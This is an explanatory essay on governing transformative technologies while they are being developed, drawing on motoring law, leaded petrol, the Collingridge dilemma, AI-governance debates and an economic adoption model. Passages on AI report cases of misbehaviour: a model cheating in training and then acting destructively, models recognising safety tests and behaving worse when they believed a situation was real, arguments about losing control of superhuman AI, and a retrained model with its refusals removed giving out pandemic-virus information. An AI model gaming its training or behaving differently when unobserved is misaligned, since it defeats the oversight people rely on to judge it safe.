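# Can humanity govern transformative technology while developing it? The arguments and the historical record

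## Why the timing of governance is a problem

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives or works, as the motor car and the internet did. Some people think the rules for such a technology must come before anyone builds it. Others think sensible rules can only come afterwards, once everyone can see its effects. A third, intermediate view is that a society can develop a technology and govern it at the same time. Whether it can depends partly on timing, since a rule can fail by coming too early or too late.

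The British Locomotives Act of 1865 came too early to suit the motor car. Parliament wrote it mainly for steam engines that hauled loads along the roads, but it also applied to the petrol cars that arrived from the Continent around 1890. Each vehicle needed three attendants, one walking in front, and could not exceed four miles an hour in the country or two in a town. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister George Shaw Lefevre told the Commons in June 1895 that the Act "practically prohibited" carriages of a kind already common in Paris, one of which had just won a trial run to Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. By 1914 nearly 400,000 motor vehicles were in use in Britain, according to *The growth of motor traffic*, a chapter of *Traffic in Towns*.

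Regulation of leaded petrol came too late. The fuel went on sale in 1923. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, soon warned a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen only gradually. The United States chose leaded petrol anyway in 1925, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead. Algeria, the last country to sell it, ran out in July 2021 (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*). The UN Environment Programme cites an estimate that banning the fuel prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

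### What governance covers, and its three timings

Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, writing for the OECD in 2018, define technology governance as the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over the development, spread and operation of technology. They include the activities of firms, civil society and communities of practitioners as well as those of governments. This definition covers laws and treaties, the conditions that funders attach to grants, professional norms and companies' internal policies. A legislature often has little to regulate until a product exists, but a funder or a professional body can act while the work is still in the laboratory.

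Rules for a technology can come before, during or after its development. Governing before development means holding back the work until the rules are in place. Governing after it means leaving the technology alone until it is in wide use, then dealing with whatever harms have appeared. Concurrent governance means making and revising the rules while still developing the technology.

British motoring law after 1896 was an early attempt at the middle course. The bill that freed light vehicles from the Locomotives Act also let a government department regulate their speed and lights. In the debate, reported in Hansard, Anthony Mundella asked Parliament to leave details such as speed out of the statute and keep them "elastic", so that the rules could change as the invention developed. Henry Hobhouse wanted to start with a lower weight limit and small-scale experiments. In 1903 Parliament required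 registration and number plates and raised the speed limit to twenty miles an hour. A royal commission studied the results and reported in 1906, and Parliament kept the 1903 Act in force as a temporary law that it had to renew.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, which is that early and late rules both tend to fail. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming and must be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify the change. Later the case for change is plain, but, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

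The knowledge problem arises in a technology's early years. Collingridge's own example, as Croy (1996) relates in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the motor car in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The parliamentary record supports him fairly well. When the House of Lords debated the motor car in July 1908, the chief complaint was dust (Hansard, 1908). Lord Willoughby cited a market gardener at Brentford who had told the royal commission that dust from the road destroyed the value of his produce. He also worried about accidents (newspapers had reported 215 deaths in 1907) and the supply of horses for the army. The dust was a real harm, though Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, thought new road surfaces would soon cure it. If Parliament had taken bold action based on what it knew in 1908, it would have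 targeted dust.

The power half concerns what happens as a technology spreads. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing one means changing many. Investment, habits and interests also build up around it. This build-up, which makes a technology hard to change, is called entrenchment. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Entrenchment mostly weakens the ability to build political support. For example, a government may keep all its legal powers over cars but be unable to win the support it needs to use them.

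A society may lose much of its power to control a technology long before it understands the harms, leaving a long period in which it has too little of either power or knowledge. In the 1908 debate, when Britain had only about 60,000 motor cars, Lord Montagu was already warning that drastic legislation would hurt a large number of workers and a large amount of capital. Cars had begun to become entrenched decades before anyone understood their main harms.

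Leaded petrol fits the dilemma badly. Henderson gave his warning within a few years of the first sale, and *Ethyl lead gas history* records that some American cities and states had bans in the mid-1920s. So there was some knowledge early, and some power to act on it. The dispute that followed was partly about what counted as knowledge. In the 1930s the scientist Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Parson, drawing on Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, describes a similar mechanism in fisheries, where political pressure favours the optimistic answer when nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear. Interests can therefore weaken a society's knowledge as well as its power, which the simple statement of the dilemma leaves out.

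There are other reasons to doubt that the dilemma always holds. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power, and question whether they still hold now that science, technology and innovation are so closely linked. Parson points out that the industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks since the 1970s, some kinds far more easily than others. The dilemma is real, but its severity varies from case to case.

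### The remedy Collingridge proposed

Collingridge thought some control was still possible despite the dilemma, though many who cite him discuss only the dilemma. Standard decision theory deals with risk, where one can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. With a new technology, he argued, decision-makers are in ignorance because they cannot even complete the list. Better forecasting would not solve this, so he gave up on the knowledge half of the dilemma and turned to the power half, asking how to keep technology easy to change.

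His answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct, on his definition, when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage, and when they can undo that damage fast and at small expense. One can put this as a rough sum:

cost of a mistake = harm per year × (years to discover it + years to correct it) + cost of the correction

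Forecasting is meant to prevent mistakes, whereas Collingridge advised assuming that some will happen and limiting the harm they do. He recommended watching continuously for errors after a decision and keeping alternatives available to switch to. He regarded keeping options open and choosing systems that are easy to control as other ways of describing the same policy.

Electricity supply is an example. A few very large power stations take many years to plan and build, tie up a great deal of capital and need specialised infrastructure, so if they turn out to be the wrong choice, people find out late and lose a lot. Many small units give up some economies of scale, but a mistake with one of them does less damage.

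By this standard, the Locomotives Act was a much better mistake than leaded petrol. It delayed the adoption of the car by a few years and was corrected by one short bill, while correcting leaded petrol took most of a century. But rules that come too early may not always be the less harmful mistake. British reformers could point to Paris, where the carriages forbidden in Britain were running. If every country forbids a technology, the people who would have benefited from it may never find out, and nobody presses for repeal.

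Croy accepts that ease of correction matters but thinks Collingridge undercuts his own case. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. If prediction is impossible, such estimates are impossible too. Croy adds that the errors may prove trivial, and that some goals, such as a cure for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible route. Collingridge had argued in *Critical Decision Making* (1982) that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, without forecasting how it will fare in the world. Croy replies that one cannot tell from such a judgement whether the flexibility is worth the money.

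Collingridge and Croy each seem to be half right. Lead times, capital costs and the number of alternatives are visible early, so a decision-maker can usually tell which of two designs would be easier to change. But deciding how much to give up for the easier one requires some idea of how bad the errors could be. Croy proposes only that the options under development always include some that are easy to correct, which is more modest than Collingridge's proposal and easier to defend.

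*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to bring public values into research, often cites the dilemma but engages little with the rest of Collingridge's work. One neglected idea is the "hedging circle". Energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build to meet it, just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Meanwhile, the existing system looks safer than the alternatives.

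Collingridge listed three obstacles to changing course besides entrenchment. The first is competition between firms or countries, which narrows the options because everyone races to develop the same technology and nobody explores alternatives. The second is dogmatism, which shields a favoured technology from criticism, particularly when a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe is the standard example. The third is scale, as with the power stations. More research into a technology's effects would not remove these obstacles, because none of them is caused by a lack of information.

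Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge's proposals. He wanted societies to avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps, but a problem such as climate change calls for large, urgent decisions. He also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or give them real influence.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem occurs when a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. For example, engineers can release a new version of a product while a legislature is still debating the old one. People often confuse this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, but the dilemma would remain even if legislatures acted quickly, because no legislature can regulate a harm that nobody has discovered.

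Lag and entrenchment can occur separately. Lead in petrol was much the same hazard in 2021 as in 1923, so the law did not have to keep up with a changing risk, and entrenchment alone would have been enough to delay a ban. Car exhaust is closer to a pure case of lag. Parson treats it as a well-understood kind of risk, yet governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. The Locomotives Act was a less familiar kind of pacing problem, because the vehicles changed while the law did not, and the outdated rule blocked the technology instead of leaving it unregulated.

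The remedies also differ and can conflict. The obvious remedies for a gap in speed are to make rules more quickly, usually by handing the details to an agency as Parliament did in 1896, or to slow the technology down. The remedy for the dilemma is to make mistakes easy to correct, including mistakes in the rules. In 1908 the government's spokesman in the Lords defended its delay over new motoring legislation by saying he hoped the eventual law would be permanent and would not need continual tinkering. On Collingridge's view, a young technology needs rules that are continually adjusted.

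A lag in governance is not always disastrous. According to Parson, control of familiar kinds of pollution usually catches up, but he counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay. Catching up fails where the harm is sudden or irreversible. Collingridge's remedy has the same limit, because people can learn from an error only if they survive it.

### Four tests of success

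A society can have a rule in place on time and still govern a technology badly. The first test of good governance is whether it avoided serious harm. This is hard to judge because, when no disaster follows, the rules may have worked or the danger may have been small all along. Only a comparison with similar places or periods can show which explanation is right.

The second test is whether society kept the benefits. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer say policy makers' task is to prevent or reduce harm while letting enterprise flourish, and they warn that early intervention can rule out technical options before anyone has explored them. The Locomotives Act may well have prevented some accidents, but it fails this test badly.

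Rules must also be legitimate, meaning that the people bound by them and the people affected by the technology broadly accept them. The twenty-mile limit of 1903 did poorly by this standard, because drivers rejected it and villagers got little protection from it. Lord Willoughby, who had voted for the limit, told the Lords five years later that it had proved impossible to enforce on the open road. He said it was no use for Parliament to pass a law "if society generally has resolved not to obey it." In the same speech, he described the people who lived beside the roads as "absolutely defenceless" against the dust.

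The last test, from Collingridge, is whether society kept its ability to correct course. A technology can look good on the other three for decades and still fail this one. Leaded petrol was useful and popular, its damage was slow to show, and American historians long treated its invention as a heroic episode, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. But this is also the test that people can apply before the harms appear. In a technology's first years, they can ask how long a withdrawal would take, what it would cost and which alternatives are still in production, while the answers are still easy to change.

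## The arguments for optimism and for pessimism

People who doubt that a society can govern a technology while developing it fall into two camps. One holds that laws and agencies are too weak to keep up, so development must stop until they are stronger. The other holds that regulators should wait, because they know too little to act early and do harm when they try. Someone who says "we can't regulate AI as we build it" may therefore want a treaty banning the technology or want governments to leave it alone.

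### Pessimists who would put governance first

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither, so individuals or small groups could one day cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research in the most dangerous areas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were coming anyway and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

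In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning nuclear physics there would fail because physicists would guess the reason and somebody would publish it, and a government could never find all the glass and batteries to confiscate. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes that to luck.

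He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something that almost everyone abhors, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

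Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar case about a single technology. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, with fatal results. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers are good, rather than by designing the mechanism that produces them. They can therefore select for behaviour but cannot directly choose the drives behind it. Evolution favoured humans who liked sugar because sugar carried energy, but once humans had more power over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and carries no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to please people in training might, with more power, pursue something as far from human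 welfare as sucralose is from food. It could harm people without malice, just as people who clear forests harm orangutans without hating them.

Yudkowsky has said that only an effective international treaty shutting AI down would count as success, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. Jakub Kraus (2025) reviews the book Yudkowsky co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He objects that the book states its conclusion with more certainty than its arguments support.

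Bostrom fits this camp only loosely. He calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising" and says that a complete end to invention would itself be a catastrophe. He would give up a few perilous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and otherwise try to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For general protection, he looks to much stronger policing, including worldwide surveillance, and to effective global governance. He says almost nothing about the dangers of those powers because he considers the dangers already well known. But like Joy, Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks control sometimes has to come first, because in some of his scenarios surveillance must be running before anyone invents the dangerous technology.

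### Pessimists who would put governance last

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls his position "permissionless innovation". In a 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that governments should deal with any problems after they appear. He thinks regulators who plan around hypothetical worst cases will also prevent many of the best outcomes.

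In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is optimistic about technology but doubts that it can be governed well. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. Facts about what people want and what things cost are scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central authority can collect them. Prices convey that information, while a planner has to guess. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If so, the public bears most of the loss from a delay, and Andreessen concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." His list of enemies, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), includes the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management.

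Hayek's argument works best where the buyer bears the costs. The price of leaded petrol did not reflect the harm lead did to other people, and scientists had to discover it. A regulator may have better information about whom petrol poisons than prices provide, even if prices are a better guide to what petrol is worth.

The camp's complaint about premature rules is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from a supporter of regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei admits that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, kept drawing lines in its voluntary safety policy that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". Anthropic had full access to the product it was writing rules for, so a legislature would probably do worse.

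Some critics of AI belong to neither camp. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which represents scholars concerned with present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. These scholars generally want regulation now, though some think the harms are too deeply rooted for reform to fix.

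### The optimists and their four premises

Optimists think it is too early to give up on governing AI, though for different reasons. Verity Harding, who once led policy work at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *AI Needs You* (2024) that democracies can shape AI because they have already shaped space exploration, embryo research and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. That slow pace would leave time to adapt.

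In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen concedes far more to the pessimists. He thinks that under present institutions someone will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He calls optimists who deny such risks foolish and those who set out to overcome them wise. He proposes "coceleration", or speeding up safety along with capability. He is hopeful because people have built institutions to deal with particular dangers before, from the Clean Air Act to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

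Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". He wants companies to test their models thoroughly and publish what they find. He wants laws that require this openness now, with stronger rules if the evidence of danger grows. He also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to autocracies, which would give the democracies a few years to build more carefully. He has a large financial stake in being right. Nielsen, writing about safety staff at AI companies generally, warns that people are very good at convincing themselves that what is good for them is good for the world.

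None of these writers sets out the case in quite this form, but it needs something like four premises:

1. People learn most of a technology's effects by building and using it.
2. Governments and other rule-makers can revise the rules as fast as the evidence arrives.
3. Society can survive the early mistakes.
4. Somebody can make developers comply.

Thierer and Andreessen would readily accept the first premise. It is a reason not to write all the rules beforehand, but it is equally a reason to wait to govern. To show that governing during development is better than waiting, an optimist also needs the other three premises.

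### Learning by building

AI supplies good evidence for the first premise. In one experiment that Amodei describes, Anthropic told a model not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model to cheat, because this would help them understand the environments. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that instruction into a statute in advance. Amodei argues from his years of building such systems that neat theories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong, including the theory that training inevitably produces a desire for power.

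The main objection is that people may draw the wrong lesson about a strong version of a technology from a weak one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's behaviour to change once it has more control over its surroundings than it had in training. Amodei himself reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could recognise some of the company's safety tests as tests. He also reports that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it took a test for a real situation. Good behaviour under test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The problem is older than AI. Nielsen notes that the physics of 1901 to 1932 looked entirely beneficial, although it contained the ideas behind nuclear weapons.

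One reply is that researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. The work on the altered test model did this, and it needed a model to examine. But this method helps only with systems that already exist. The first premise seems true as a claim about where knowledge comes from, but the knowledge may still come after the harm.

Pessimists who ask for rules in advance also have a problem, because nobody can describe the danger precisely. Nielsen points out that if a human can work out a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. The lack of a detailed scenario is therefore little evidence that superhuman AI would be safe, but it leaves legislators very little to write a rule about.

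### Revising the rules in time

Nielsen describes a "safety loop", in which people notice a harm and then change the technology or the rules. The loop runs quickly when the harm is immediate and visible to customers. For example, after several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built safer aircraft.

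The loop runs slowly when harm builds up over years or falls on people who never bought the product. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. The loop worked well in that case, and manufacturers switched to the chemicals known as CFCs. But nobody understood for decades that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually agreed to replace them under the Montreal Protocol. It helped that Du Pont, the largest producer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. Following Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available would have made the replacement easier by design.

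The second premise therefore holds much better for some harms than for others. Even where it is true, it can be of little use, because rules that change as soon as evidence arrives will still come too late if the evidence takes thirty years.

AI also raises the pacing problem. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a new model in a laboratory changes little until people put it to work. Amodei grants that adoption takes time, but says that the delays "merely buy us time" and that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. Slow adoption also does not protect against a danger that needs only one user, so the argument from slow adoption is much stronger for jobs than for weapons.

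A more promising reply is to write first rules that produce evidence. Amodei supported laws in California and New York that require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Lawmakers can pass such laws before they know which dangers are real, then use the disclosures to target later laws. This approach fits fairly well with both Collingridge's point that regulators know too little early on and Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered, though it still depends on someone acting on the disclosures.

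### Surviving the first mistakes

Bostrom's black ball argument directly contradicts the third premise. Optimists can answer that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. Nielsen adds that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even as science and technology gave individuals more power. One explanation is that norms, institutions and habits of cooperation improved faster than weapons did. Bostrom accepts the record but denies that it shows much skill, because a society that keeps drawing from the urn can have a perfect record until it draws a black ball.

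A second answer is that people who want to kill millions usually can't. Amodei suggests that those able to create a plague may also be less likely to want to, since they probably have years of training, a good career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola and failed. It turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection, which nobody designed, by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of an expert virologist.

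Reducing the number of would-be attackers would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, and so how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the supply of attackers moves it down by about 0.3 of one step:

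fall in risk ≈ log₁₀(2) ÷ steps in the range = 0.3 ÷ 3 to 0.3 ÷ 6 = 10 to 5 percentage points

If a single attacker is enough, halving the number achieves almost nothing.

The third premise cannot be true of technology in general. It was true of the motor car, whose early mistakes killed people in numbers that a society could absorb, but it may well be false of an engineered pandemic. An optimist can reasonably make the narrower claim that governing during development works for technologies whose errors are survivable, and that other technologies need rules before they are developed. But Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too, since someone must first judge how bad the errors could be. Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about that judgement for AI.

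### Making developers comply

Competition is the usual reason for doubting the fourth premise. Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Nielsen argues that competition also shapes safety work inside companies. The firms that grow fastest dominate over time, so safety work gains staff and influence when it helps growth and tends to lose them when it slows growth. He does not blame bad motives, and thinks a well-meaning chief executive would make little difference.

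Even a developer that follows the rules may be unable to stop others from removing its product's safeguards. Nielsen cites an exercise in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group had participants ask an AI model for help obtaining the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The standard version typically refused. A version that someone had retrained to remove its restraints gave some participants nearly all the key information, though they might have found it elsewhere more slowly.

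*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) uses history to argue the opposite. Ordinary regulators have stopped whole technologies without a police state or a world government. American rules made new nuclear power plants uneconomic for decades, and research slowed in other countries too. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. According to the essay, this is possible because innovation clusters in a few cities and depends on capital, skilled people and the rule of law, so a cluster crushed by regulation does not simply reappear abroad. Copying an existing technology is far easier than inventing one, so it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread. Attempts at control have also failed, as when the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing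 them.

Much depends on whether there is a control point, meaning something developers need and others can use to enforce rules. Uranium is one for nuclear weapons, unlike the glass and batteries that would suffice in Bostrom's thought experiment. AI looks closer to the uranium case for now, because training the leading models takes a lot of expensive hardware. At several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Amodei thinks chip controls could hold back autocracies for a few years, after which they would make their own chips.

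These examples support the fourth premise less than they seem to, because they show that governments can stop a technology, while the optimist's argument requires that governments can steer one. Rules that make reactors too expensive to build prevent accidents, but they also give up the electricity those reactors would have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite American nuclear power as proof that stopping a technology is possible, and Thierer could cite it as proof that regulators go too far.

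### Whether people can govern, and whether they will

"Humanity can govern AI" may mean that the tools and institutions are within reach, or it may be a prediction that people will use them. Evidence for the first claim does not always support the second. One success shows that something is possible, but anyone predicting whether it will happen also needs to count the failures and ask who stands to gain from blocking the rules.

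Amodei is much more confident about what people can do than about whether politics will allow it. He lists workable measures, then reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. In what he calls "the trap", AI is so valuable that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. He thinks the public worries about AI far more than policymakers do, which gives him some hope. But he says this concern has not yet produced effective policy and is partly about minor matters, such as the water data centres use.

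Optimists and pessimists also disagree about what is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can build superhuman AI safely with anything like present methods, but they believe governments could agree to stop, and they cite the Cold War and the ozone layer as crises that humanity handled. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers can probably make AI safe, but that stopping, or even substantially slowing, is "fundamentally untenable". He has since argued for pacing the frontier, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Each side is hopeful about what the other considers nearly impossible, so "optimist" and "pessimist" are poor guides to what either thinks governments can achieve.

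Nielsen's partial theory, based on nuclear weapons, pollution and the ozone hole, is that societies respond better to a threat the worse they collectively expect it to be. That shared expectation is missing for superhuman AI, and he thinks some companies are deliberately sowing doubt. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* likewise argues that successful bans come from concerted effort and should not be expected by default.

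Predictions about governance may affect the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups they studied treat the future of AI as more or less settled, and that this narrows the policies governments are willing to consider. People who are sure that regulation will fail have little reason to work on it. But confidence that things will go well can be just as damaging. Nielsen complains that many enthusiasts for rapid AI development treat safety as easy and as somebody else's job. The kind of institutions he admires do not get built if everyone leaves the work to others.

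## An economic model of adopting a technology while learning its risks

When a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming, waiting has a value that economists call option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares three choices. A firm that deploys the technology now earns money immediately but cannot recover what it spent. A firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own business. A firm that runs a limited pilot pays a little to learn and can still abandon the technology. The pilot has option value only if the firm really can abandon the technology and the potential loss is limited.

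A society faces much the same choice, except that some of the losses fall on people who had no part in making it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled how fast a society should adopt a technology that will probably do good but may prove disastrous. They described their model as a first step, and a journal published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

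### How the model works

The economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each uses either an old technology, O, or a new one, N, which improves faster. An imaginary planner, who wants the greatest total benefit for society, decides when each sector should switch.

The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"). Every sector still using it then suffers damage each year. Most sectors would want to go back to the old technology, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

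| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technology | 1 and 1.1 at the start |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth in Q_O and Q_N | 1% and 3% |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value | 5% |
| μ | The planner's belief that a disaster is coming | 10% at the start |
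| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 0.1 (ten years on average) |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N | 2 |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 50% or 5% |

A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one. The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming but learns something from every year without one, because a quiet year is more likely if the technology is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

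dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman sum up the assumption as "no news is good news". The belief therefore falls as long as nothing goes wrong. Starting from 10%, it reaches 3.9% after ten such years.

To decide whether a sector should switch, the planner compares what it gains now with what it might lose later. After a disaster, a sector that can go back produces Q_O, which grows at g_O. The present value of that output is Q_O/(ρ − g_O). A sector that is stuck produces αQ_N but suffers damage of δQ_N, and the present value of the difference is (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N). This is negative when the damage exceeds the output, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their main case. The planner should adopt the new technology in a sector if

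αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output per year. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ), times the chance of being stuck (η), times the loss from being stuck.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, the new technology is 10% better than the old one, so the gain from switching is 0.10 a year. The cost of being stuck is

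1/0.04 + 1.1/0.02 = 25 + 55 = 80

If the chance of being stuck is 50%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 0.40 a year, four times the gain, so the sector should wait. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.04 a year, less than the gain, so the sector should adopt at once.

The sector that waits should switch after about 6.2 years. By then the new technology is about 25% better than the old one, and the planner's belief in disaster has fallen from 10% to 5.6%. If the planner learned nothing, the wait would be about 15.5 years.

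The break-even chance of being stuck is 12.5%. A cheap way of making the technology easier to remove could therefore save six years of delay, which quantifies the benefit of Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy's objection that one must predict the errors still applies, because the planner needs values for μ, λ and δ, which are little better than guesses in a technology's first years.

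### Slow adoption, and slower for faster technologies

Some sectors would suffer more damage than others. The planner starts with the least dangerous ones and adds the rest as disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption usually begins slowly and then speeds up. This pattern depends on sectors differing in how much harm they would suffer. When Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors differ in how much they would gain, learning pushed adoption towards a fast start and a later slowdown.

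Another version of the model uses values meant to resemble AI: a 20% initial chance of disaster, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance of being stuck. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

A better technology can be worth adopting more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's power, and rapid growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. But faster growth also makes the old technology fall behind sooner, which favors adopting earlier. In the example above, the best wait is 6.6 years when the new technology grows at 2% a year, 6.2 years at 3%, 7.9 years at 4% and about 11 years at 4.5%, so faster growth clearly lengthens the wait only at the higher rates.

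The result also requires damage that is large and grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth speeds up adoption if the damage is smaller than the sector's output or is a fixed amount. Someone who accepts the model could therefore favour quick adoption of a technology whose worst harms are modest, but delay for one whose harms grow with its capability.

### Why firms adopt too early, and what regulators can do

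Firms use the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they bear themselves. In the example, a firm that bears half the damage will adopt the technology after about nine months, more than five years before it should. Firms may also adopt uses in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so one of the most harmful uses could come first.

A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. For the firm in the example, the tax starts at 0.275 a year, more than a quarter of what the old technology produces, and initially falls by about 6% a year. It eventually disappears only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows (λ > g_N).

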